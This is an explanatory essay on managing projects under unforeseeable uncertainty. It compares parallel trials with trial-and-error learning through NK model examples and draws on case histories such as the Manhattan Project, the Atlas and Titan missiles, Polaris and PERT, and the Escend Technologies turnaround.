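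A learning team improves its solution step by step, using the factors it knows about. When a hidden factor appears, the team adds it to its model and searches again from its current solution. A team that runs parallel trials carries out several separate searches, and its success depends on whether it compares their results before or after the hidden factors appear.

Sommer and Loch compared the payoffs of parallel trials and trial-and-error learning with and without unforeseeable uncertainty, at different levels of complexity and different costs of each. Their paper's keywords include the NK model and the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A local search can get stuck on this problem too, at a route that no small change will shorten.

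In Sommer and Loch's simulation, learning does better than selectionism when there is unforeseeable uncertainty and the team cannot run its trials in a realistic user environment, meaning one that reveals the project's true market performance. Without unforeseeable uncertainty, the best number of parallel trials rises as complexity grows, but with it the best number may fall, because the hidden factors make the trials less and less informative.

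A small NK calculation illustrates the second result. Suppose a project has ten factors, two of which are hidden, and both hidden factors turn out to differ from the team's defaults. Each factor interacts with *K* others chosen at random. A visible factor contributes what the team measured only if it interacts with neither hidden factor, and the chance of this is (9 − *K*)(8 − *K*)/72. The table gives this chance and the approximate correlation between a design's payoff in the team's tests and its payoff in use. The correlation is lower than the chance because the contributions of the hidden factors also change. The last column uses the cost per trial (3) and standard deviation (20) from the earlier example of normally distributed payoffs.

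| *K* | Visible contributions that stay the same | Correlation between tests and use | Trials worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 4 |
| 1 | 78% | 0.72 | 3 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.52 | 2 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.36 | 2 |
| 4 | 28% | 0.23 | 1 |

With four interactions per factor, the tests are so uninformative that a second trial is not worth running. The calculation leaves out an opposite effect because it picks designs at random and keeps the spread of payoffs fixed. When teams search for good designs, higher complexity also creates more local peaks where they can get stuck, which is a reason to run more trials. Higher complexity therefore lowers the best number of trials only if the loss of information outweighs the effect of the extra peaks, so Sommer and Loch's second result can happen but is not a general rule.

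De Meyer and colleagues explain the loss of information in terms of the team's decisions. A team that misses an important variable in a simple project can still make sound decisions about the variables it sees. In a complex project, the missing variable interacts with the others and may make those decisions irrelevant.

### Early and late selection

An invented example shows how much the timing of the choice between designs can matter. A team has three designs, which score 9, 7 and 5 in bench tests. In the field, a hidden factor changes each score by an amount that depends on how strongly the factor interacts with the rest of that design.

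| Design | Bench score | Field score, few interactions | Field score, many interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 8 |

With few interactions, the hidden factor takes 3 points from every design and the ranking stays the same. A team that picks A after the bench tests gets 6, and so does a team that pays to take all three designs into the field. A team that starts with A and learns also gets 6 at first, but it can then adjust the design to the factor it has discovered. Because the parts hardly interact, it can recover some of the lost points without redoing the rest of the design. Learning is therefore the best response when unforeseeable uncertainty is high and complexity is low.

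With many interactions, the ranking reverses. Early selection picks A and gets 2, while late selection picks C and gets 8. A learner who starts with A and adjusts it in small steps climbs from 2 to 6 and then gets stuck, because the route from there to C leads through worse designs. Learning therefore beats early selection here but loses to late selection.

Late selection succeeds here only because the team kept C, which had the lowest bench score. If the team had saved money by taking only its two most promising designs into the field, it would have chosen B and scored 4, below the learner's 6. A manager who uses bench tests to shorten the list has already selected early, even if the final choice comes later.

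Loch and colleagues turn the simulation results into a table of recommendations.

| | Low unforeseeable uncertainty | High unforeseeable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **High complexity** | Run parallel trials and keep the best | Run parallel trials, but choose only after the unforeseen factors have become known |
| **Low complexity** | Plan, with ordinary risk management | Use trial-and-error learning |

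When only complexity is high, the team knows which factors matter but can't work out the best combination, so it tries several. Sommer, Loch and Dong later tested the recommendations on startups in Shanghai.

In 2006 Loch and his coauthors published two pieces of advice that appear to conflict. De Meyer and colleagues wrote that learning becomes more attractive relative to selectionism as complexity increases in a project with important unforeseeable factors. In the table, however, Loch and colleagues recommend selectionism when both complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty are high. The two statements are consistent if they assume that the team chooses at different times. De Meyer and colleagues base theirs on the loss of information from parallel trials, which hurts a team that has to choose before the hidden factors appear. In the example, early selection gives 2 and learning gives 6.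 Loch and colleagues assume that the team can keep every trial going until it has field results, which gives 8. If it can't, they consider selectionism useless.

Managers of complex and novel projects therefore need to find out whether they can test several complete versions with real users. Loch and colleagues mean market tests of fully working prototypes, including the product range and its promotion. A laboratory comparison of unfinished designs does not meet this condition, however many designs it includes.

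Loch and colleagues describe a startup that makes chemicals for purifying industrial sewage. The performance of its products depends on their composition, the temperature, the humidity, the container, small differences between laboratories and the habits of employees at the customer's plant. The company doesn't know all the factors and cannot untangle how they interact. It has signed cooperation contracts with several institutes and laboratories, and it routinely tests multiple formulations before launching one. Some products still fail. Loch and colleagues present this as an example of selectionism, but the company chooses a formulation before the launch, which is early selection at least with respect to anything that appears only at the customer's plant. The failures are consistent with the simulation's results on the risk of early selection, though they could have other causes.

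De Meyer and colleagues suggest another approach for projects with important unforeseeable factors, in which the team learns first and starts parallel trials once it has reached fairly stable ground. In the example, the team could take A into the field, discover the hidden factor and build it into the bench test. B and C would then score 4 and 8 on the bench, and the team could choose C without taking B into the field. The drawback is one disappointing field trial and the time it takes. The approach works only if the new bench test reproduces the factor accurately and no other important factor remains hidden. Loch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure of this until well after a new product has become established. They advise managers to ask, before choosing among trials, whether they have good reason to believe that the unknowns have diminished.

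The costs of the two responses can also change the ranking. Late selection beats learning by 2 points in the example, so learning comes out ahead if the additional trials cost over 2 points more than the learner's rework. De Meyer and colleagues mention Japanese consumer electronics companies in the early 1990s, which released one product after another to see what sold, and MTV, which tried out programs on the air. Where both trials and learning are cheap, as in internet auctions, they recommend many small experiments that evolve over time. Loch and colleagues argue that cost differences are usually unclear or small compared with the differences in potential value. They give no figures to support this, and it seems implausible for a project like Circored, where a second full-size plant would have roughly doubled the construction bill.

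### How real searches differ from the simulation

According to Wall, a management researcher at the University of Klagenfurt, most computer models of managerial search use some form of hill climbing. Engineers can do better when they understand why a design failed. They might see that three settings have to change together and jump from A to a design near C, which would remove the main disadvantage of learning. On the other hand, a searcher in most of these models can examine a neighboring design and reject it without putting it into practice, whereas the Circored team often needed days to find out whether an idea was any good. Hill climbing may therefore make learning look less powerful than it is, but also quicker. Laboratory tests of how people search can help settle how powerful learning is, but not how long it takes in a real project.

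In a standard landscape model, a design always has the same payoff, so one test is enough to evaluate it. Results in a real market are less reliable, because a good product can have a bad quarter. *Cautious Exploitation*, a more recent simulation study, distinguishes problems of discovery, where a good alternative is hard to find, from problems of evaluation, where it is hard to recognize. Thomas Edison had to search through a huge number of possible filaments for his light bulb, but he could see whether each one glowed brightly enough. A company that changes how it organizes product development may not know whether the next failure was caused by the new method or by bad luck.

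The study replaces the landscape with a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. Each alternative succeeds with its own unknown probability, and an organization has to learn from experience which ones are good. After each result, it moves its estimate for that alternative a fraction of the way toward the result. Suppose it rates its current approach at 0.7 and the next best at 0.6, and the current approach then fails, which counts as 0. An organization that moves its estimate halfway lowers it to 0.35 and switches. One that moves its estimate a tenth of the way lowers it to 0.63 and stays, though a second failure in a row would lower it to 0.57 and make the organization switch.

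The study found that slow updating works best when alternatives are hard to evaluate, provided the organization nearly always chooses the one it currently rates highest. Slow updating averages out luck, while repeated disappointments still lead the organization to try something else. If alternatives are easy to evaluate, the organization does better when it deliberately explores, because otherwise it settles for the first satisfactory one. If payoffs shift over time, it should update slightly faster.

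This finding complicates the advice to learn by trial and error, because a team that changes its plan after every bad result will abandon some good designs. Standard landscape models exclude this mistake and allow only the opposite one, staying with an inferior design. But updating slowly is also risky, in a way the bandit simulation does not examine. When an unforeseen factor first appears, it may look like ordinary bad luck, and a cautious team will take longer to recognize it. How fast a team should update depends on how clear the evidence is. Engineers who open a pipe and find ore stuck to the walls don't need to wait for a second case, but a poor month of sales is much weaker evidence.

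Noise also affects late selection. Suppose designs B and C have true field scores of 4 and 8, but each observed score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 4. If the team observes each design once, it will rank B above C about 24 percent of the time. If it averages four observations of each, this falls to about 8 percent. The team therefore has to keep the trials running until the hidden factors appear and then collect enough observations to tell the designs apart, which raises the cost of the trials.

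How each team searches can also mislead a manager. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, used an NK simulation to study how well selection eliminates weaker organizations while they are still adapting. They found that selection makes systematic errors, which depend on how the organizations search. A team that makes quick, small improvements can lead at the first review even if a team exploring more widely would eventually do better. This gives managers a reason to delay their choice even when no hidden factor is involved. Running more trials won't correct the error if the manager judges every trial too soon.

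Sommer and Loch define parallel trials as independent, which rules out sharing between them. Lenfle criticizes the framework of Loch and his colleagues as mostly static, because it takes the possible solutions as given at the start and covers only how to choose among them. He argues, from a study of the Manhattan Project, that managers can also combine solutions or add new ones along the way. The NK model suggests that a team can take the best part of each design and expect the parts to work together if there are few interactions, but that with many interactions, a component that performs well in A may fail in C. Combining designs is therefore hardest in the complex projects for which parallel trials are recommended in the table.

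Teams can share knowledge about hidden factors more easily than they can share components. Once one team finds that ore sticks to the pipes, every other team can test for it, even if their plants have nothing else in common. Parallel trials then also produce learning, and the team that makes the discovery may contribute more than its own score reflects. Comparing only the best final payoff leaves out this benefit.

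The simulation compares the two responses at a given level of complexity, but managers can sometimes reduce that complexity. Lenfle reviews research on modular products, which designers divide into parts with few connections between them. Several teams can then work in parallel on the same module without disturbing the rest of the product. In NK terms, a modular design lowers *K*, so a hidden factor in one module is less likely to change the ranking of designs for another. Teams can test those designs earlier and with more confidence, unless the unforeseen factor creates a connection that the designers thought they had removed.

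A further difficulty is that trials can harm other people, and a team that discards a disappointing design cannot undo the injuries or pollution it caused. If each of *m* field trials costs *c* and has a probability *q* of causing harm worth *L*, the expected value of late selection is the expected best payoff minus *m*(*c* + *qL*), because every trial adds expected harm but only the best one provides the payoff.

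Suppose each field trial in the example has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that costs 30, so the expected harm is 1.5 per trial. Leaving other costs aside, late selection with three designs is worth 8 − 4.5, or 3.5, and learning that exposes the public to the danger once is worth 6 − 1.5, or 4.5. If learning takes three rounds of field tests that are each as dangerous as a separate trial, its value falls to 1.5 and late selection is better again. But a learner can redesign the product or stop after the first accident, while three teams that start at the same time may all have dangerous designs in use before anyone receives a warning.

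## Historical cases of parallel trials

The standard example of parallel trials is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Nelson was already using it in 1959. According to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*, the project mobilized 130,000 people at its peak and took just under three years. Lenfle used the published histories to study what its managers did with their parallel approaches once work had begun.

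### The decision to build everything at once

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, met scientists at the University of Chicago in October 1942. He asked about the margin of error in their estimate of the material each bomb would need. He expected 25 or 50 percent, but they told him the estimate was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. He concluded that he could not plan the production plants sensibly, but he went ahead with them anyway.

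The Manhattan Project could build a bomb from either a rare form of uranium, which is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which was only discovered in 1941. By that year, scientists had identified seven methods of separating uranium, and the project eventually used three. Researchers in Chicago studied twelve processes for separating plutonium. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, wrote in 1942 that five uranium methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could set them six months or a year apart, so dropping some might mean unknowingly choosing a slower one. The leaders still soon cut the five to two. That October, Leslie Groves, the project's director, decided that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

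The government feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By November 1942 the leaders had decided to go from research to full-scale production without a pilot phase. The chemical company DuPont designed and built the plutonium plant while scientists were still doing the research it depended on. The Circored partners also went straight from the laboratory to a full-size plant, but with a single process and no backup.

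Uranium and plutonium were well suited to parallel trials because their difficulties were different. Uranium was fairly well understood but hard to separate, while plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown. A surprise in one path was therefore unlikely to ruin the other. The two paths did share one assumption, that the same bomb design would work for both.

### The crisis of 1944

Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, had his scientists study three atomic bomb designs but gave them very unequal resources. The "gun" design had first priority because it built on long experience with conventional weapons. A small group worked on a second design, implosion, as a backup. An even smaller group studied a third that everyone considered too radical to be ready during the war. Most of the effort went into a plutonium version of the gun, because the scientists expected that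 they could adapt it for uranium with minor changes.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a prototype reactor. It was far less stable than the earlier samples, which had come from a different process. By July the scientists were sure that the gun design would never work with plutonium, which left them without a design for that material. The gun design could still use uranium, but the uranium plants had missed every delivery date, so the project did not have the uranium to build it.

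Oppenheimer took two weeks to reorganize the laboratory around implosion. His staff tried several overlapping approaches to each of the many open problems. They settled on a design around the end of February 1945, and Groves reluctantly agreed to pay for a full test, which succeeded that July.

Lenfle presents this as a case of unforeseeable uncertainty, but by his own account the scientists had identified the problem early and were trying to measure it. Only its size surprised them. They could have entered it in a risk register, and the implosion group was in effect the contingency plan. The episode is therefore better evidence for keeping a backup against a known doubt than for running parallel trials against unforeseeable events. It also illustrates a point from Sommer and Loch's simulation, that trials mislead when they are run under unrealistic conditions, because the early samples were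 not representative of reactor plutonium.

By contrast, the rescue of the uranium path drew on thermal diffusion, a separation method that the leaders had rejected at the start as less promising than the others. The physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop it independently for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that the method could slightly enrich the uranium first and that its product could feed the other plants. Groves hired an engineering firm to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant in 90 days. A production committee then studied how best to combine the processes, and by April 1945 it had confirmed that the three methods worked best in series.

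| Approach | Role in 1942–43 | What managers did with it in 1944–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Leading uranium method | Made it the last of three stages |
| Gaseous diffusion | Rival uranium method | Made it the middle stage |
| Thermal diffusion | Rejected | Added it as the first stage |
| Plutonium | Backup for uranium | Carried it through alongside uranium |
| Gun design | First priority | Finished it for uranium only |
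| Implosion design | Backup | Made it the laboratory's main task |

Processes used in series can meet a target that none of them meets alone, as an invented example from water treatment shows. A city has to remove 99 percent of a pollutant, and it has three processes that each remove 80 percent. If the city runs a contest and keeps the best process, it removes only 80 percent. If it runs the water through all three in turn, and each removes 80 percent of what reaches it, 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8 percent, of the pollutant remains, which meets the target.

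The leaders selected among the uranium methods early and discarded one they later needed, thermal diffusion. They had judged it as a complete solution, and it was weak by that standard. They could bring it back only because another organization had continued the work with its own money, which few project managers can count on.

### Choosing, combining and adding

Lenfle uses this history to argue that theorists, from Nelson to Loch and his colleagues, wrongly reduce parallel trials to an either/or choice. The project ran that way until mid-1944, when it reached a dead end. Its managers then moved resources from one trial to another, combined trials they had planned as rivals, and added one they had earlier rejected.

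Loch and his colleagues can fairly reply that their framework already lets a team mix the two responses, and that moving staff from the gun to implosion is one such mix. A team that adds a trial midway is applying trial-and-error learning to its list of trials, since it changes its plan in response to news. Lenfle reports that Loch's group advises managers to organize communication among parallel teams and to use the knowledge from trials they don't select. Loch also accepted the historical point in *Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch, 2010), which attributes the success of the founding projects of the 1940s and 1950s to parallel trials combined with trial-and-error iteration.

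Combination is harder to fit into Pich and colleagues' formula, where the payoff from selectionism is the highest among *m* policies, because running three plants in series was not one of the *m*. They could rightly say that Oppenheimer learned something and wrote a new policy, but he could write it only because the parts existed. A trial can therefore be worth more than its chance of winning suggests, and a manager who ranks trials by their stand-alone results will undervalue some of them. Lenfle is right that the theory has no rule for spotting these cases or estimating what they are worth.

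He does identify the condition that made this combination possible. The uranium plants all made the same product at different levels of enrichment, so one could feed another without changing how it worked. The uranium and plutonium paths had no such connection, so managers could only choose between them or finish both. This condition matches the NK model's lesson that parts of rival designs are easiest to combine when they hardly interact.

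Lenfle also cites the engineer D. L. Marples, who argued that designers need to attempt at least two radically different solutions, because a single attempt gives a biased view of the problem. If Marples is right, a second trial has some value even when the first one works.

### Experiments without a theory

When the scientists switched to implosion, they entered a field where nobody had a theory to test. *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019) compares the scientists' work with innovation researcher Stefan Thomke's principles for managing experiments in companies. It finds that the principles don't allow for three conditions they faced: a lack of theoretical knowledge, inadequate measuring instruments, and no existing organization for the work.

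In a summary of the article, Gillier explains that the scientists had no hypotheses to choose between and ran the first tests to see what happened. Crude results suggested ideas, which led at once to changed tests, theoretical recommendations and new experiments. He adds that it was nearly impossible to tell whether theory or experiment came first.

Models of selectionism assume that a trial yields a payoff that managers can compare with other payoffs. Early tests at Los Alamos did not yield one, and because the instruments were of doubtful accuracy, the staff could not always tell whether an odd result came from what they were testing or how they measured it. In such a phase, parallel experiments are a means of learning, and a manager who uses them to pick a winner is choosing too soon. Gillier and Lenfle's 2015 working paper describes Thomke's principles as ill adapted to the unknown. The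 published abstract refers more mildly to the principles' "boundary conditions", which is about as strong a claim as one project can support.

### Atlas and Titan

The Air Force took up the same methods a decade later, in peacetime, in its program for intercontinental ballistic missiles under General Bernard Schriever. The program's first missile, Atlas, had a thin airframe that kept its shape through internal pressure, and some advisers feared that it would collapse under stress. In July 1954 a scientific board recommended developing a second missile, which became Titan. The fear turned out to be unfounded, according to the historian Jack Neufeld, quoted in *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) on the defense-procurement blog Acquisition Talk. Titan had a more conventional structure, offered more room for growth and gave the Air Force a second source of major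 components.

According to Air Force / Space Digest (1964), Titan had to overcome criticism that it duplicated Atlas. The critics had a point in hindsight, because the danger that prompted the second missile never materialized. But a backup has to be judged by what people knew when they chose to build it, and Atlas was not an obvious success at the time. The same magazine mentions a day when the fifth Atlas in a row exploded.

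Schriever's organization also hired second contractors for some components. According to Johnson's *The USAF and the Culture of Innovation*, it did so to raise the chance of technical success, give the first contractor a reason to perform, and keep work moving while the Air Force decided what to do. Schriever also overlapped research, production and installation, a practice he called "concurrency". Trevor Gardner, the civilian official who backed him, summed up the reasoning: "We have to buy time with money."

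In 1955 a missile decision needed 38 approvals or concurrences, and a contract for an industrial facility took an average of 251 days. After Schriever obtained a direct line to the Secretary of Defense's office, the wait fell to 43 days by 1958. Working this fast also caused financial disorder. Officers sent contractors letters telling them to start work before the terms were settled. Ramo-Wooldridge, the firm that gave technical direction, often persuaded engineers to change a design without documenting the change. When procurement officers compared the records with the work, they found large unbudgeted overruns. Johnson traces these overruns to haste and missing paperwork, so they are evidence against the way Schriever ran the program more than against duplication.

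### Running parallel teams

Managers of parallel teams have to decide how to reward them, how much they should tell one another and when to stop one. Pich and colleagues recommend shared rewards, but Schriever relied partly on rivalry, since his second contractors were a constant threat to the first. Rivalry may also have limited the sharing of information in the missile program. Convair, which built Atlas, and other contractors resented Ramo-Wooldridge's insider position and refused to send the firm documents it was supposed to receive. This problem hardly arose at Los Alamos, because everyone worked for one laboratory. When the plutonium gun failed, its staff moved to implosion.

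Los Alamos also had a weekly colloquium, where staff heard how their specialized work fitted with everyone else's. Groves thought it served mainly to keep up morale and a sense of common purpose. Schriever held monthly meetings known as "Black Saturdays", where project officers had to report their difficulties. He and his senior staff then assigned each problem to someone in the room. Schriever's format suits parallel trials well because it brings out bad news that competing teams would rather hide. But too much exchange can make the teams alike, as with Sewall Wright's herds.

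Lenfle reports that Loch's group advises managers to prefer results that hold up across different trials and conditions, and to select early because options cost less at the beginning. The advice to select early is hard to reconcile with the group's recommendation to select late in complex projects with many unknowns. The leaders of the Manhattan Project narrowed their uranium enrichment methods early, and this hurt the project.

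Oppenheimer compromised when he stopped the plutonium gun. He told Groves in July 1944 that work on it should end immediately, but that the new measurements might not be completely correct. For one month, therefore, the laboratory should be able to resume the work with a delay of no more than a month, and it should not permanently lose any essential people or equipment.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the measurements are wrong, and that restarting takes one month if the team is still available and six if it has scattered. Keeping the team available then saves an average of 0.05 × 5, or a quarter of a month, so the rule is worthwhile if it delays the main effort by less than about a week. Managers should be able to reverse the decision to stop a trial for longer when the evidence against it is more doubtful.

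According to Lenfle, parallel trials require someone who can see all of them at once and has the authority to move people among them. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few who knew the whole Manhattan Project, and they had the government's full support.

### Polaris and the turn to control

Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, argue that the Manhattan Project was quite different from Polaris, the Navy's program to launch ballistic missiles from submarines, although historians often group the two. Their framework, C-K theory, describes design as an exchange between concepts, which nobody yet knows to be feasible, and existing knowledge. They trace the contrast to whether the knowledge base was "splitting". Roughly, knowledge is non-splitting when established rules and separable modules settle many of the design choices, and splitting when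 each choice keeps opening alternatives that existing knowledge can't settle. Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, whereas Manhattan's explored several solutions at once. The state of the team's knowledge is therefore a better guide to whether a project needs parallel trials than how ambitious its goal is.

The Polaris project also produced PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. *How PERT Transformed Project Management*, the consulting firm Booz Allen's own account, traces it to a 1957 dinner in Washington with the Navy's project office, where one of the firm's analysts sketched the work as a diagram on the tablecloth. PERT maps a project as a network of tasks, which makes it useful for coordinating a submarine fleet and a missile that have to be ready together. Like a risk register, the network contains only what someone has thought of. Pinney's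 *Between craft and system* describes how project management spread in the late 1950s and 1960s around PERT and the critical path method, as military contracts required contractors to use them.

Lenfle and Loch blame the wider change on Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and centralized control. Defense Department and NASA codes made phased planning the standard. Under this approach, managers define the mission and the system first, then carry out the work in stages with a decision at the end of each. The Project Management Institute, a professional body, taught this standard to a generation of managers. Lenfle and Loch argue that it confined the profession to moderately novel engineering with a clear mission. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* quotes them as saying that experienced managers at their seminars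 react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project really worked.

Their history is persuasive about how the standard spread, but McNamara can't be the whole cause. Overruns had forced Schriever to agree in November 1956 to submit cost estimates, more than four years before McNamara took office, so the desire for control was partly a response to real losses. Phasing also leaves more room for learning than their history implies. As Acquisition Talk points out, RAND's economists, who favored parallel development, also wanted the Air Force to finish testing a weapon before producing it. A team can change its plans after a phase that ends in a test. Phasing does harm when the team has to specify the result before the first phase begins.

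### How far the successes can be trusted

Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project because it was already the leading illustration of the parallel approach and had produced a major breakthrough. Atlas and Polaris also reached their goals. Histories of successful programs can show how managers used parallel trials, but not how often such trials fail. Estimating the failure rate would require a list of programs chosen without regard to results, including those in which every approach failed for the same reason. The closest examples of waste in these cases are Titan, which wasn't needed for its original purpose, and the years Los Alamos spent on a plutonium gun, and both belonged to programs that succeeded.

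A project that had relied on the plutonium gun alone would have failed, because the gun could not work with that material. But nobody can observe how one uranium method would have done with all the money and talent that Groves spread across several. The choice between uranium and plutonium turned out not to matter for getting a first bomb, since each path delivered one in August 1945, three days apart, although both had looked likely to fail in the spring of 1944.

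Lenfle denies that wartime conditions limit his findings. He argues that plentiful resources let managers use many strategies, which researchers could then observe. This is a fair defense of his claim that managers can combine and add trials, but it leaves open whether doing so is worth the cost when budgets are limited. Costs also varied greatly within the project. According to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, Los Alamos took only 4 percent of the $2 billion total, or about $80 million. The rival bomb designs therefore cost little compared with the rival production plants, and an ordinary company could duplicate designs far more easily than plants.

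Justifications written at the time also call for some caution. In *Rationale for Concurrent Development of Titan ICC Force and Minuteman System*, Blasingame (1958), an Air Force colonel, listed possible arguments for developing Titan alongside Minuteman, a newer missile. He wrote that he was responding to "the need for a rationale", and he intended the arguments for briefings. Organizations that want two programs can usually find reasons for both, and uncertainty is an easy reason to cite.

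Lenfle and Loch have become more careful about recommending a return to the old methods. In *Has Megaproject management lost its way* (2017), they still argue that some of these methods would improve large projects today. But they concede that managers might not be able to repeat some of the early successes in the same way, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer conflicting stakeholders.

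## Case studies of learning as the project proceeds

Few companies can pay for parallel trials on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Most choose one approach and revise it as surprises appear, and researchers have followed some of their project teams. *Managing Project Uncertainty*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by De Meyer, Loch and Pich, covers 16 projects in fields including pharmaceuticals, telecommunications, construction, airships and Internet startups. The researchers interviewed team members and read project documents over five years.

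Even skilled managers, who set decision milestones, managed their risks and repeated design steps to keep everyone working on the same product, had projects that ran late, went over budget or were abandoned. The researchers repeatedly found that managers treated all uncertainty alike, and they blame the problems on this mistake.

This explanation is plausible, but the study can't test it. The researchers developed their types of uncertainty from case studies like these, and the type a project faced is easy to see once its surprises have appeared, whereas a manager has to judge it beforehand. A fairer test would record a team's judgment at the outset and compare it with later events, which is roughly what Loch and two coauthors tried to do at the startup Escend Technologies.

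### Probing a market with early products

Sun Microsystems began the project that became Java as a remote control for household devices. Java ended up as a programming language for the World Wide Web, which did not exist when the work started. Loch and colleagues cite it to show how common unknown unknowns are in new markets, where a company may not even foresee who its customers will be.

In *Marketing and Discontinuous Innovation*, Lynn, Morone and Paulson (1996) present detailed case studies of how General Electric developed CAT scanners, Corning optical fibers, Motorola cellular phones and Searle the artificial sweetener NutraSweet. They argue that the usual advice to listen to customers was of little value because nobody yet knew who the customers would be. They call the alternative "probe and learn". The company offers an early version of the product to a likely market, learns from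 the response, revises the product or its choice of market, and tries again. These early probes help the company find out what to make, whereas an ordinary market test measures how well a nearly finished product will sell.

CAT scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into a picture of a slice of the body, show why one attempt may not be enough. One early type moved the X-ray tube and detectors across the patient, turned them slightly and repeated this until the scan was complete, which took 18 seconds. General Electric's 7800 model rotated continuously and usually took 9.6 seconds, but its design tended to leave light and dark rings in the images. Doctors who used the machine could tell the company whether the extra speed was worth the rings.

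All four products succeeded, so they are weak evidence that probing causes success. *Learning is the critical success factor in developing truly new products*, a later article on the same four products, has the same weakness. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies with radical products use probes, and that a quarter of the companies succeed whether or not they probe. Then 20 of the 25 successful companies used probes, even though probing made no difference. A researcher who picks four of those 25 at random has about a 38 percent chance of picking only companies that probed.

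Lynn (1997), in *Organizational Team Learning for Really New Product Development*, examined 13 successful and unsuccessful projects at three companies. Because the sample includes failures, a researcher can check whether the failed teams learned in the same way as the successful ones, but 13 projects are too few to separate the effect of learning from that of better technology or better managers.

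Collecting feedback is only part of learning. According to earlier research summarized in *Market Feedback and Team Commitment in Radical Product Innovation Process* (Berchicci and Tucci, 2008), a team has to acquire new information from the market, absorb it and then act on it. A team strongly committed to its original idea might interview many customers and explain away everything they say.

### Looking for gaps in knowledge

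A company can't wait for the first unk-unk before deciding how to run a project. It chooses a manager, signs contracts and sets targets at the start, and each of these choices makes later changes easier or harder. Loch and colleagues therefore ask whether a team can tell in advance that unk-unks are likely. They propose dividing the project into *K* sub-problems and writing its payoff as

Π = *f*(Π<sub>1</sub>(*S*<sub>1</sub>), …, Π<sub>*K*</sub>(*S<sub>K</sub>*))

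Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of factors that affect sub-problem *i*, and *f* combines the results. If no factor belongs to more than one set, the team can solve each sub-problem separately. In practice the sets usually overlap, but a good division keeps the overlaps small.

For each sub-problem, the team then asks how much relevant experience it has, how many of the known factors it has dealt with before, how many are new to it, and how many tests it has run. The answers give a rough rating of the gaps in its knowledge. The team can plan its work on a sub-problem unless the gaps are large, in which case it should expect unknown unknowns and prepare to learn or to run parallel trials.

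The rating identifies gaps in knowledge rather than specific events, so the critics' objection that diagnosing the unforeseeable is a contradiction largely doesn't apply to it. De Meyer and colleagues report that project teams often sense the limits of what they know.

The critics still have a point about the list of sub-problems, because the team draws it up from its own picture of the project and so doesn't rate any area missing from that picture. A team may also feel most confident about the area where it has unknowingly made a wrong assumption. Loch and colleagues concede that no process can guarantee finding every relevant area, and claim only that a systematic search improves the odds.

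### Escend Technologies

Escend started in Silicon Valley in 1999. Its software was meant to connect manufacturers of electronic components with the independent sales firms, or "reps", that sell those components to makers of electronic equipment. When an equipment maker's engineers choose a component for a new product, the component's manufacturer has a "design win", but another company may later build the product and order the parts. Escend wanted everyone involved to share one customer record.

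By the middle of 2003 Escend had spent $16 million of venture capital and was asking for $6 million more. It had only four manufacturers and 20 rep firms as customers, and sales had stopped growing a year earlier. The board thought the company was explaining itself badly and rewrote the presentation, but no new investor was interested. In July Elaine Bailey, a partner at the venture capital firm Novus Ventures, took over as interim chief executive. She had run a rep firm in the 1980s. She had three weeks to recommend whether Novus should invest again.

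Bailey discussed the problem regularly with Loch and Michael Solt, who became her coauthors. She interviewed all 30 employees and the four manufacturers, then went through expense reports and telephone records. She found from the records that the salespeople spent little time talking to customers. The company had reported $15 million in likely sales, but the real figure was $256,000. She then divided the turnaround into ten problem areas and rated each one.

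| Problem area | What Bailey found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Customer need | Unclear whether customers would buy, and why | High potential for unk-unks |
| Industry readiness | No similar software had succeeded, and adoption was slow | High potential for unk-unks |
| Product functions | Missing features, and updates only once a day | Foreseeable, with a possible unk-unk |
| Spending | $650,000 a month | Variation |
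| Top management | Complacent and untrustworthy | Foreseeable |
| Sales team | Too little activity, inflated results | Foreseeable |
| Headcount | 30 employees, many of them performing poorly | Foreseeable |
| Locations | Sales offices in five states, developers in four | Foreseeable |
| Development team | Outdated or inexperienced, and uncooperative | Foreseeable |
| Customer support | A strength of the company | Not a problem |

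For most of these areas, Bailey set targets and deadlines as in any other turnaround. She removed the top managers, closed offices and let 25 of the 30 employees go. The old software was so rigid that a small change could take up to 200 hours to check. Three newly hired software and database designers built a web-based layer around the working core, so they could add features without rewriting the core. The first large customers tested the new layer in September and liked it.

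At the same time, she ran an open inquiry into what customers needed and whether the industry was ready. She traveled to meet customers, analysts, academics, managers of similar startups and investors who had turned Escend down. Her team wrote the company's assumptions on a whiteboard, with questions whose answers might disprove them. For instance, Escend assumed that manufacturers were losing orders after a design win, so the team asked them how often a design win led to an order, how much money they lost when it didn't, and how much their reps influenced the result. The team revised the board as the answers came in.

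After three weeks Bailey concluded that the product was in demand, the market was large enough and competitors were well behind. Novus and another firm, NIF Ventures, invested $7 million in August 2003. But in October she held what she called a "No Good News" board meeting and told the directors that the original business model would not work. She said she had a better one in mind and promised a new plan within 30 days.

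The three weeks of interviews had therefore not uncovered the main problem, but they led the investors to pay for the further inquiry that did. Bailey's own firm was one of the two investors, so the funding is not strong evidence that outsiders found her diagnosis convincing.

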